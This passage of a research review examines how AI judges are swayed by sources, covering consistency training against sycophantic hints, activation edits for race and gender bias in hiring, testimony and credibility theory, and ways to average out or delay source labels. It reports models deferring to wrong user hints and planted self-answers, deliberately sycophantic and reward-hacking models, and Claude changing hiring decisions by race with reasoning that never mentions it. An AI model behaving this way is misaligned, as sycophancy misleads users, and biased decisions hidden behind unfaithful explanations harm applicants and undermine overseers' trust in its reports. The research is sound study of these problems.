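where the first probability comes from the model in training and the second from the frozen copy.

Before training, three open models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. BCT reduced this to 11.2% and the on-policy method to 8.1%. Some of those choices were mistakes the models also made without a hint. After subtracting these, Han and colleagues attributed only 1 to 3 percentage points to the hint under the on-policy method. This method needs more computation than BCT but did less damage to other abilities. On three general tests, BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points, compared with at most about 7 for the on-policy method.

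Both studies tested only hints that named a wrong answer. A model that ignored every suggestion would therefore score as well as one that could tell good suggestions from bad.

### Correct hints lose their influence too

Gupta and colleagues included correct hints to test selectivity, the ability to resist a misleading hint while still using an informative one. They trained two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The hint always came before the question and was correct for 239 of the questions.

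The researchers first checked that training worked against wrong hints. The table shows how often a wrong hint made a model abandon the correct answer it gave without the hint. The "other hints" are five kinds the models did not see in training, such as a misleading argument or worked examples with wrong answers.

| Training | Gemma: trained hint | Gemma: other hints | Llama: trained hint | Llama: other hints |
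|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods worked on the hint they trained against, but the benefit carried over only partly to other hints. One of those hints places a wrong answer earlier in the conversation as if the model, rather than the user, had given it. Before this training, Llama kept the planted answer 75.1% of the time. RMCT reduced this to 25.6%, but the other three methods left it between 58.0% and 63.8%. A model that has learned to disregard the user's opinion may therefore still defer to an answer it appears to have given itself.

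RMCT's results on Gemma look better than they are, because the trained model answered D to 54% of the questions that had no hints. A model that always answers D is perfectly consistent but useless, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining a consistency objective with an ordinary one that rewards good answers. Gupta and colleagues discarded five of the seven training settings they tried for RMCT on Gemma because the model had collapsed, usually giving the same letter for nearly every question.

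To test selectivity, the researchers took questions that a model got wrong on its own, both before and after training. They added a hint naming either the correct answer or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the hinted answer before and after training.

| Training | Gemma: correct hint | Gemma: wrong hint | Llama: correct hint | Llama: wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
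| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The two drops differed by at most about 7 points, and where they differed, the correct hint usually lost more. In the ACT comparison, a correct hint changed Gemma's answer from wrong to right on 66% of the questions before training and 9% afterwards. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing other results, but they had correctly predicted in advance that every method would make both models less likely to follow correct hints.

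The models were small, but the problem may also affect larger ones. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Tang and Khanna trained two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters towards a target equivalent to BCT's. The models became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

### Why the training cannot teach selectivity

All four training objectives reach their best value when the hint changes nothing, whether or not the hint is correct. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of questions right on its own, and a user's hints for the same questions are right 90% of the time. A model that satisfies any of these objectives perfectly will still get 60% when it sees the hints.

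BCT can train a model to reject correct answers. Of the 239 training questions with a correct hint, Gemma's blind answer differed from the hint on 144 and Llama's on 114. In those cases, BCT trained the model towards a wrong answer.

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing BCT's targets. One variant shifted the targets towards the hinted answer, as if the hint had a fixed chance of being right. Another used the answer key to correct a wrong target whenever the hint was right. Both variants preserved more of the influence of correct hints but left the models more vulnerable to wrong ones. With the answer key, Gemma's use of correct hints still fell by 24 points, and its use of wrong hints fell by 23.

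Rewarding the model for correct answers, rather than for matching its blind answer, may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2026) that used this reward in reinforcement learning, with hints that were correct half the time. The models kept performing well when the hint was correct. But this method requires known answers, which a developer may not have for essays or political arguments.

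### The position of the hint, and the route it takes

The training also worked much less well when the hint moved. ACT and AttCT removed more than 90% of the cases in which a wrong hint changed a correct answer when the hint came before the question, as in training, but less than 10% when it came at the end of the prompt. Llama trained with BCT followed wrong hints at the end about a fifth more often than it had before training. The main exception was Llama trained with RMCT, which showed a 97% reduction with the hint before the question and 62% with the hint at the end.

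Hints near the end are stronger before training, but that does not explain the difference. Among hints that were about equally strong before training, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the effect when the hint came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them.

The same weakness could matter for source labels, since a judge trained only on author names above an essay might still react to a signature below it. When Gupta and colleagues spread BCT's hints over four positions, the training also worked on hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it became half as effective on hints at the start. Correct hints still lost their influence.

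To find out why some errors remained, Gupta and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another. Earlier work had identified a few heads that carry a hint to the model's answer. In cases where a trained model still followed a wrong hint, they replaced the activity of those heads with their activity on the same prompt without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%.

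The route from hint to answer therefore still worked after training. For ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers, which suggests that training weakened the signal before it reached these heads. A hint that the earlier layers do not weaken can still change the answer by the same route. Further training on ordinary instructions made the models follow hints more often, but it did the same to the original models, so this is not clear evidence that the effect of consistency training wore off.

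### From stated opinions to inferred authors

Gupta and colleagues used hints that stated or marked a particular answer to a multiple-choice question, and did not test sources that a model has to infer from a text. Extending the method to inferred sources would require pairs of prompts that differ only in the source. Such pairs are easy to make for a source label, because a developer can delete the label. To make a judge indifferent to dialect, the developer would need the same argument in two dialects and, as with rewriting, would have to change the wording without changing the argument. A thorough rewrite would also leave ACT and AttCT little to compare, since they rely on words that both prompts share. BCT and RMCT compare only answers, so they could use such pairs.

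Training a judge to match the answers it gives when labels are deleted would not solve the problem either, because those answers can already be biased by source cues in the text. If the judge takes 8 points off essays in a certain dialect when no name is present, a perfectly trained judge will take off the same 8 points when the name is there.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained open models to have particular faults and then applied consistency training. To produce sycophancy, they used maths problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Models trained this way also confirmed wrong answers.

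ACT increased this sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by an average of 10.0 points, but this increase was not statistically significant. But both consistency training methods reduced reward hacking, ACT by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models whose blind answers were usually good, while the blind answers of the deliberately sycophantic models often contained the fault. This explanation may be incomplete, since the researchers' example of a blind prompt is a maths question that contains no user opinion to agree with. The problem also depended on earlier training. Among Llama 3.1 models, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but had almost no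 average effect on versions already trained to follow instructions.

### Editing what the model represents

A developer can directly edit the model's internal representation of the source instead of training on pairs of prompts. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in hiring, after finding that instructions did not keep bias low in realistic prompts.

Adding details about Meta to the prompt raised Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates from about 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning removed the gap, but the gap returned when the employer would accept only the top 10% of candidates.

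The gaps were similar after the researchers deleted the company's language about diversity, so that language did not explain the results. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

For the college test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line to each résumé saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, so removing the names had not kept race from affecting the decision.

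The edit relies on the finding that models often represent a concept as a direction among their activations. Activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. If points for texts about Black and white candidates tend to lie on opposite sides, the line between the two groups' averages gives a direction for race. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers run the model on invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues that differ in race, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
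2. They subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the direction u.
3. They measure how far each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, they move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. If the two groups' averages lie at 2 and 6, activations at 1 and 7 both move to the midpoint, 4, and their positions in all directions perpendicular to u stay the same. The researchers did the same for gender. They used the midpoint because setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

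The edit requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on four open models. It reduced the gaps from as much as 11 points to typically less than 1 point, and never more than 2.5. The edit also worked in the college test, although the researchers had found the direction in scenarios unrelated to colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

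The edit also seems to have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient towards both groups. In the realistic setting, the model accepted 67.0% of candidates with the edit, up from 53.5% without it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but raising a disfavoured group to the level of the favoured one increases the average by only half the gap. Even the largest gap they report for any combination of model and prompt, 15 points, would account for only 7.5 points of the 13.5-point rise. The study did not compare the edited model's decisions with blind ones, so it is unknown whether the edit moved them closer together or further apart.

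### Why editing can reach inferred identity

Hiding identity by deleting words requires finding every word that reveals it, while editing the model's internal representation of identity can work without finding them all. A name, a college and a volunteering job may all lead the model to represent a candidate as Black. If that representation affects the decision, neutralising it blocks the influence that all three have through it. The college stays in the résumé, so the model can still use it as evidence of education.

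The edit blocks only effects that pass through the representation, so a judge could still mark down a dialect without linking it to a group. The edit may also remove legitimate information that lies along the same direction.

Karvonen and Marks edited one direction for race, using only Black and white candidates, and one for gender. A model that judges essays might see work from thousands of authors, publishers and other models, and each characteristic that should not count would need its own direction or set of directions. A direction that works in one setting may also fail in another. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study in which Nguyen and Tan erased race-related information from two smaller models. Bias fell by about half, but the method worked poorly when the wording of the prompts changed.

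Erasing information from a model's representations also has a mathematical limit. Researchers have long tried to remove protected attributes so that no linear classifier, which adds up the activations with fixed weights, can recover them. Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can be done perfectly if the groups have the same average representation. But a language model can combine activations in more complicated ways, so it may still recover the attribute.

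For example, suppose that two activations always have the same sign for texts from group A and opposite signs for texts from group B. If positive and negative values are equally common, both activations average zero in each group. The difference between the averages is zero, so the procedure finds no direction to edit. A later layer could still separate the groups perfectly by multiplying the two activations, because the product is positive for group A and negative for group B.

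Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions and did not try to erase every trace of race and gender. Their results are good evidence that the edit reduced bias in the hiring prompts they tested, but a model could still encode race and gender in another form and use that information on a different task.

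## When should the source count as evidence?

Consistency training made models ignore correct hints as well as wrong ones. Whether that is a loss depends on what the source could have told the model about the question. If a stranger reports that a bridge ahead is closed, a driver who can't see the bridge has only the stranger's word to go on, so it matters whether the stranger is honest and has been there. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. If the stranger instead claims that 2,021 is not a prime number because 43 × 47 = 2,021, the driver can check the multiplication, so it doesn't matter who made the claim.

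### Relying on someone's word

Bayes' rule shows how much the speaker can matter. Suppose that a claim has a 30% chance of being true before anyone speaks. A careful source asserts such claims 90% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false. After the careful source asserts this one, the probability that it is true is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%.

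A careless source asserts such claims 60% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false. The same words from this source raise the probability from 30% to only about 39% (0.18 / 0.46).

A model that can't see the source has to give both assertions the same probability. If the two sources are equally common, the best single answer is 56%. That is right on average but 23 points too low for the careful source and 17 points too high for the careless one. A model that accepts any claim above 50% would accept everything the careless source asserts, although most of it is false.

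In practice, listeners are also unsure how reliable a source is. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, include this doubt by averaging over the two possibilities:

P(report | claim true) = P(report | claim true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | claim true, unreliable) × P(unreliable).

Doubt about the source limits how far any evidence can move a listener. Suppose the listener gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and its source a 60% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source is equally likely to make the report whether or not the claim is true. Evidence that would raise the claim's probability to 90% if the source were fully reliable then raises it to only 74%. Even conclusive evidence raises it only to 80%, because the source may have got the evidence wrong. The same calculation applies when the claim is false.

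Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They asked 97 sixth-form students in Wales how convinced a listener should be by short arguments, such as that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students gave higher ratings when there was more evidence and when the source was better. More evidence and a better source together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the theory predicts, but this extra increase was much smaller than either separate effect.

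### When the argument is on the page

Although the drug example looks like an argument, the listener still needs to know its source, because nobody in the conversation can check that the fifty experiments took place. The listener can check the proof about 2,021 without knowing its source.

An expert's opinion is useful mainly because experts tend to base their opinions on good evidence. A reader who has all of that evidence, and can assess it as well as the expert, learns nothing more from knowing who holds the opinion:

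P(claim true | argument, source) = P(claim true | argument).

An argument "screens off" its source if, once the reader has assessed the argument, knowing who made it gives no further evidence about whether its conclusion is true. Few real arguments fully meet this condition. They may rest on premises the reader can't check, include a step the reader lacks the skill to judge, or leave out evidence.

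Omissions are especially hard to spot because everything on the page can be true. Suppose a trial of a useless drug has a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck, and a trial of an effective drug has an 80% chance. A university laboratory runs one trial and publishes the result either way. A manufacturer runs 20 and publishes one favourable result, if it has any. When the drug is useless, the laboratory has a 5% chance of publishing a favourable result and the manufacturer has a 64% chance. If the drug had a 30% chance of working beforehand, a favourable report raises that chance to 87% when it comes from the laboratory, but only to 40% when it comes from the manufacturer. A reader who verified every detail of the published trial would still need to know who ran it to judge how strongly it supports the drug.

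Whether the source is needed also depends on the question. A teacher marking how well an essay supports its conclusion can ignore the author's record, because the argument is all on the page. A patient deciding whether to take the drug needs to know whether the conclusion is true, and may need to know who ran the trials. The models' preference for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in medicine but not in computer vision is defensible if the task is to decide which findings to trust.

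DeepSeek Reasoner's reaction to the Taiwan statement is hard to defend on either question. The author's nationality does not affect whether the argument is coherent, and it is weak evidence about whether the position is correct. If anything, someone who disagrees with their government's official position is less likely to be repeating it.

### Credibility and prejudice

A listener who takes the speaker into account can also misjudge the speaker. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) calls it a "credibility deficit" when a speaker receives too little credibility. If the listener's prejudice against the speaker's social group causes the deficit, the speaker suffers testimonial injustice. If a philosopher discounts a colleague's view on ethics after wrongly concluding from a website that the colleague is a medical doctor, the colleague suffers a credibility deficit but not testimonial injustice,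 because the philosopher made an honest mistake.

Fricker says listeners should match a speaker's credibility to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, and does not ask them to ignore who is speaking. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) calls this rule the evidentialist norm. In conversation, listeners often apply it quickly by relying on generalisations about social groups, some of which Fricker regards as proper and others as prejudiced.

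The main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in Alabama in 1935, is on trial for raping a young white woman. The evidence shows that her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury still disbelieves him and convicts him.

Hiding Robinson's race would have removed the prejudice and left the evidence about his arm. But the prosecutor asks why he ran from the house if his conscience was clear. Robinson says he was scared, which makes much more sense to a juror who knows what a Black man in that position had to fear. A jury that didn't know his race would lose this explanation, just as the French employers who received anonymous résumés lost a possible explanation for gaps in employment.

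Fricker's remedy is for listeners to learn to correct for their own prejudice. Auerback (2021) examines this argument critically in *Just How Testimonial, Epistemic, Or Correctable Is Testimonial Injustice?*. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* extends the duty to institutions such as the police, juries and complaints panels. The correction must be deliberate and requires attention to the source. For example, an accent can lower a speaker's credibility even if the listener never learns the speaker's name, and the listener has to notice the accent to correct for it.

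This standard compares the credibility a speaker receives with the credibility the evidence supports, whereas the usual measures of source-driven bias compare a judge's answers across sources or with its blind answer. A judge that gives 56% to both the careful and the careless source shows no bias on either of the usual measures, but it gives the careful source 23 points too little. Fricker would not call that an injustice, since no prejudice caused it, but it still disadvantages the careful speaker.

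Fricker also argues that giving someone too much credibility rarely wrongs anyone, partly because credibility is not usually scarce. This argument is less convincing when an LLM judge ranks applicants, because extra trust in one applicant's claims can keep another from getting an interview.

### Questions that depend on group differences

A model that ignores groups can't answer questions about them. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were built on the idea that groups should be treated the same. They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them the same in the other half.

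Four of the sets test facts, on religion, occupations, US law and asylum. The other four depend on values, and cover harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Examples include:

- A clothing store bans anything worn on the head. Should it be able to refuse a job applicant's baseball cap or hijab? Only the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice.
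- Were Catholics or Protestants better able to argue for asylum in the US because of persecution in Mexico in 2014? Protestants.
- Should a Lakota tribal member or a white American avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize? The white American. If the costume is a tiara, either may wear it.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. DiffAware is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the correct group. CtxtAware falls when the model also distinguishes between groups that it should treat the same:

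CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions).

Random guessing gives one third on each. A model that always treats groups the same has a DiffAware of 0.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two older fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

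Ordinary instructions against bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, especially on the questions about values. They also reversed correct factual answers. A model that had recognised that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither women nor men were. One of the four instructions, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, asked the model to answer as if all protected characteristics had been removed. A model that follows it has to ignore the fact the question is about, so part of the decline comes from following an unsuitable instruction. Telling models to pay more attention to group differences raised DiffAware on the value questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

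### A missing ability or a default rule?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models have difference awareness but often apply the easier rule of treating everyone the same instead of working through the harder question. To discourage this, they have the model first decide whether group membership is relevant to the question, and then answer it.

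The experiment covered ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, and the four question sets about values. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware score of the five prompting methods in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. The table shows averages over the ten models. Overall accuracy covers both halves of each set.

| Question set | DiffAware, direct answer | DiffAware, two steps | Overall accuracy, direct answer | Overall accuracy, two steps |
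|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the models recognised more of the differences that mattered but also made more unwarranted distinctions, so their average accuracy did not improve. Eight of the ten models judged group membership relevant in more than 96% of the affirmative action questions, though it was relevant in only half of them. GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware score rose from 77% to 90%, but its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. GLM-5.1's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 55% to 71%.

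Accuracy improved on the questions about harmful assumptions and phrases. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' first-step decisions with the wrong ones, average accuracy was still 39% and 70%, so little of the improvement came from correctly judging when groups differ.

The researchers also looked for the two principles inside seven open models. They kept each affirmative action question the same, switched the first-step decision and recorded which neurons (individual units in the network) changed most. Turning off the neurons associated with group differences lowered DiffAware by an average of 14 points, and turning off those associated with equal treatment lowered accuracy on equal-treatment questions by 20 points. Turning off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. When the models answered directly, the equal-treatment neurons were more active on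 over 70% of questions in six of the seven models.

This is good evidence that models lean towards equal treatment by default and that a prompt can change this, but much weaker evidence that they know when to depart from equal treatment. Models may also make some errors because they lack the relevant knowledge. Zhang and colleagues excluded the factual sets for this reason, but the affirmative action answers also depend on US wage and employment figures. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the answer key. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting users choose the sets that fit their values.

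Reminders about bias still cause problems for newer models. Zhang and colleagues asked models to answer again, using either one of two such reminders or a plain repetition of the question. The DiffAware score, averaged over these three prompts, fell in 33 of the 40 combinations.

### The case for staying blind

The unwarranted distinctions support an argument for hiding the source even when it is relevant, because a decision-maker who is free to use the source may use it badly. In the Bayes example, a judge who confused the careful source with the careless one would be wrong by 40 points about both, while the blind judge is wrong by 23 and 17. Knowing the source helps only if the judge's beliefs about it are accurate enough, and the jury's beliefs about Tom Robinson were too inaccurate to help.

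Claiming that a source is relevant can also be a pretext for bias. An employer who prefers one ethnic group can usually find a reason why a language or a hobby matters for the job, and a language model can supply such reasons fluently. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a plausible reason for rejecting the janitor's loan application and another for approving it. An auditor can easily check whether a prompt contained a label, but not whether a judge gave the label the right weight.

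These are good reasons to hide an applicant's race from a model that decides on loans. They are less persuasive when hiding the information guarantees mistakes, as it does in the examples of the hijab and the manufacturer's unpublished trials. A reasonable default is to hide the source unless someone can explain, before seeing the case, what knowing it would add.

### A test of relevance

A developer can test such an explanation in four steps:

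1. Write down the exact question. "Does this argument support its conclusion?" and "Is the conclusion true?" can require different information.
2. Name the fact that the source would supply, such as that the author saw the event, had a reason to omit evidence or is covered by a particular law. A general impression that such people are unreliable is not enough.
3. Look for a more direct way to learn that fact. A witness's own record is better evidence than the average record of the witness's group, and a premise that the judge can check may need neither.
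4. Apply the same reason to another group, or to a case where it would favour the opposite conclusion. If it no longer seems acceptable, it is probably a pretext.

| Question | Information about the source | Use it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this essay on Taiwan support its conclusion? | The author's nationality | No | The whole argument is on the page |
| Does this drug work? | The manufacturer ran the trials | Yes | Unfavourable trials may be missing |
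| Did a hospital ward have three drug errors last month? | The author is a nurse on the ward | Yes | The author was in a position to know |
| May a store forbid this headwear? | The applicant's religion | Yes | The law protects religious practice |
| Is this accountant qualified? | The applicant volunteers at a mosque | No | The résumé lists the qualifications |

Some details are relevant but also reveal identity, such as Mandarin on a résumé in Singapore. If the job requires Mandarin, the employer can say so in the advertisement and ask every applicant about it. The judge then learns whether each person can do the work without guessing from their ethnicity.

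## Can a model correct for the source by taking account of it?

Knowing the source can be useful even when it should not affect the answer. A developer who knows which texts came from which group can measure how much a judge favours one group and try to subtract the difference. Awareness-based methods give the decision procedure the source so that it can correct for this bias. They range from statistical adjustment during training to prompting the model to reason about the author.

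### Fitting with the source, then averaging it out

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) studies models that set prices or decide who qualifies for a service. Such models often leave out race, gender and age but use proxies such as postcodes. In Pope and Sydnor's method, the developer includes the protected characteristic when fitting the model, then gives everyone the same average value of it when making predictions.

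Suppose a company trains a model on past essay scores to grade new essays. Half the past essays come from group A and half from group B. The groups are equally skilled, but past graders gave A's essays an average score of 76 and B's an average of 70. A harmless stylistic habit, such as opening with a question, appears in 80% of A's essays and 20% of B's.

If the developer leaves the group out, this style marker partly takes its place. Four fifths of the essays with the marker come from A, so their average score is

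0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 70 = 74.8,

while the average for essays without it is

0.2 × 76 + 0.8 × 70 = 71.2.

The model therefore gives the marker a weight of 3.6 points, although the marker has nothing to do with skill. Since the marker is more common in A's essays, the average prediction for A is higher by 3.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.16 points.

If the developer includes the group as an input, the model can separate the marker's effect from the group's. A's essays average 76 with or without the marker, and B's average 70 either way, so the marker gets a weight of 0 and the group a weight of 6. For a new essay, the developer sets the group to its average value. The prediction is 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 70 = 73 for everyone, so the gap is 0. The developer needs to know who wrote the past essays but not who wrote the new one.

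*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the same two rules for insurance premiums. For a text with features x and possible sources s, they are

unaware prediction = Σ E[score | x, s] × P(s | x)

averaged prediction = Σ E[score | x, s] × P(s),

where E[score | x, s] is the expected score and the sum runs over the sources. Only the weights differ. When the unaware model sees the marker, it in effect assumes an 80% chance that the author belongs to A. The averaged model uses 50% whatever the essay looks like. The two predictions agree if the source says nothing about the score once x is known.

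Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the method to predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date. In their hypothetical example of 50 Black and 50 white defendants, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. Leaving race out raises the weight of a record from 54.1 to 70.7 percentage points, because the record absorbs part of the effect of race.

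| How the model uses race | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black |
|---|---|---|
| Includes it | 20% | 80% |
| Leaves it out | 32% | 67% |
| Includes it, then averages it out | 37% | 64% |

The last row still has a 27-point gap, because more of the Black defendants have a record. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the record is itself biased, and Yang and Dobbie know of no systematic way to correct for that. With real data from New York City, their method would have detained substantially fewer Black defendants than commonly used algorithms.

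### When averaging removes nothing

The essay example depends on three assumptions: the groups are equally skilled, the marker is unrelated to skill within each group, and the graders added the same 6 points to every essay from A. Suppose instead that the graders ignored the group and gave 10 extra points to any essay with the marker. A's essays would gain 8 points on average and B's 2, so past scores would show the same 6-point gap. But a model that includes the group would give the marker a weight of 10 and the group a weight of 0, so averaging over the group would leave the whole gap in place.

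Graders who penalise a dialect without thinking about who speaks it create this second kind of bias. The method can't remove it unless someone decides that the dialect shouldn't count. The method can also overcorrect when part of the 6-point gap reflects a real difference in essay quality that the model's other features don't capture.

The averaged score of 73 is also a compromise. If B's scores were fair and A's were inflated, everyone should get 70. As with instructions to ignore the source, closing the gap between groups doesn't show that the scores are right.

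Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from an American programme for unemployed workers, and Yang and Dobbie tested theirs on court records. Both datasets consist of recorded variables, whereas a language model reads free text. A developer could train a judge model on essays with source labels and average its predictions over the labels. But if the text reveals the source, a flexible model may learn the graders' bias from the text and make little use of the label. Averaging over the labels would then correct only part of the bias.

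### Averaging over several stated sources

Users of commercial models can't refit them, but they can repeat a source swap on every text and combine the answers:

1. Submit the same text in separate requests, each with a different source label.
2. Average the scores.
3. If the scores differ by more than repeated requests with the same label do, ask a person to review the text.

Suppose two essays make the same argument, one in standard English by an author from group A and one in a dialect by an author from group B. The judge adds 2 points for a group A label, subtracts 10 for a group B label, and subtracts 8 for the dialect.

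| Essay | Label A | Label B | Average of the two | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 72 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Dialect | 64 | 52 | 58 | 62 |

With their true labels, the essays score 72 and 52, a gap of 20 points. Averaging reduces the gap to 8, but deleting the label does the same with half as many requests and without lowering both scores by 4 points. Every version contains the dialect, so averaging doesn't remove the penalty for it. The labels don't hide the author either. When Gloire and Mitra let a model keep every plausible candidate from a list of five, it kept an average of 1.95, and the real author was among them 61.6% of the time.

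The main advantage of comparing scores under different source labels, rather than deleting the label, is that developers can see when the judge is sensitive to the source. A 12-point difference between labels shows this sensitivity, while a single blind score doesn't. Like any source swap, however, the comparison can't detect a penalty for dialect.

Averaging scores across labels works best when a label has the same effect on every text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared pool, so the selections had no writing style to recognise. The judges did not favour their own selections when the source was hidden, but when labels were added, they raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those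 labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Scoring every selection under both labels and averaging the results should therefore spread much of the effect evenly, although the experiment supports this only indirectly.

With political labels, the average score depends partly on which labels the developer chooses. In Loi's study, GPT-6 Sol's ratings of the national-security argument average 0.499 across two labels, CODEPINK and the College Republicans. Replacing CODEPINK with a second organisation that suited the argument would probably raise that average. False labels can also look implausible. Loi reports that the model's written evaluation expressed doubt that CODEPINK was the source. A judge that lowers its score for this reason is penalising a mismatch the developer created.

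### Judging first and revealing the source later

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they know about a suspect before they compare fingerprints. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

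Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners start with the evidence from the crime and only later see the suspect's fingerprints or other reference material. They receive further information in sequence, starting with the most relevant, objective and least biasing items. For instance, a detective should watch the camera footage before reading an eyewitness's statement. The FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because an official investigation had found circular reasoning in its wrongful identification of Brandon Mayfield from a fingerprint.

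An LLM judge could follow the same order:

1. The judge scores the text without a source label, and a program saves the score.
2. The judge learns the source and may revise the score.
3. For any change, it must name the fact that the source supplied and explain why that fact matters to the question.
4. If the reason is irrelevant, the blind score stands.

A judge could first rate the methods of the drug trial in the previous section, then learn that the manufacturer ran it and lower its confidence in the result, because the manufacturer might not have published unfavourable trials. A judge would have no comparable reason to lower its rating of the Taiwan essay after learning the author's nationality.

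In the closest test with language models, an exploratory audit run between December 2025 and January 2026, Loi used 15 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o. The model usually rated a policy argument with no source, then rated the same text attributed to each of six sources in turn. In one conversation, Claude gave a score of 0.65 to an unattributed argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt. The score stayed at 0.65 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician from the pro-business FDP, but fell to 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, co-leader of the centre-left SPD. Claude's explanation was that the position seemed inconsistent with the SPD's usual views on public spending.

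In another conversation, the score for an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Lindner. Claude reasoned that the economic problems must be severe if a fiscal conservative had changed sides. That can be a good reason to believe the conclusion, provided the politician really did change sides to their own disadvantage, but it is a poor reason to rate the same argument as stronger. Scoring the argument blind first therefore didn't stop the source from affecting later scores, but it made the change visible and the reason open to challenge.

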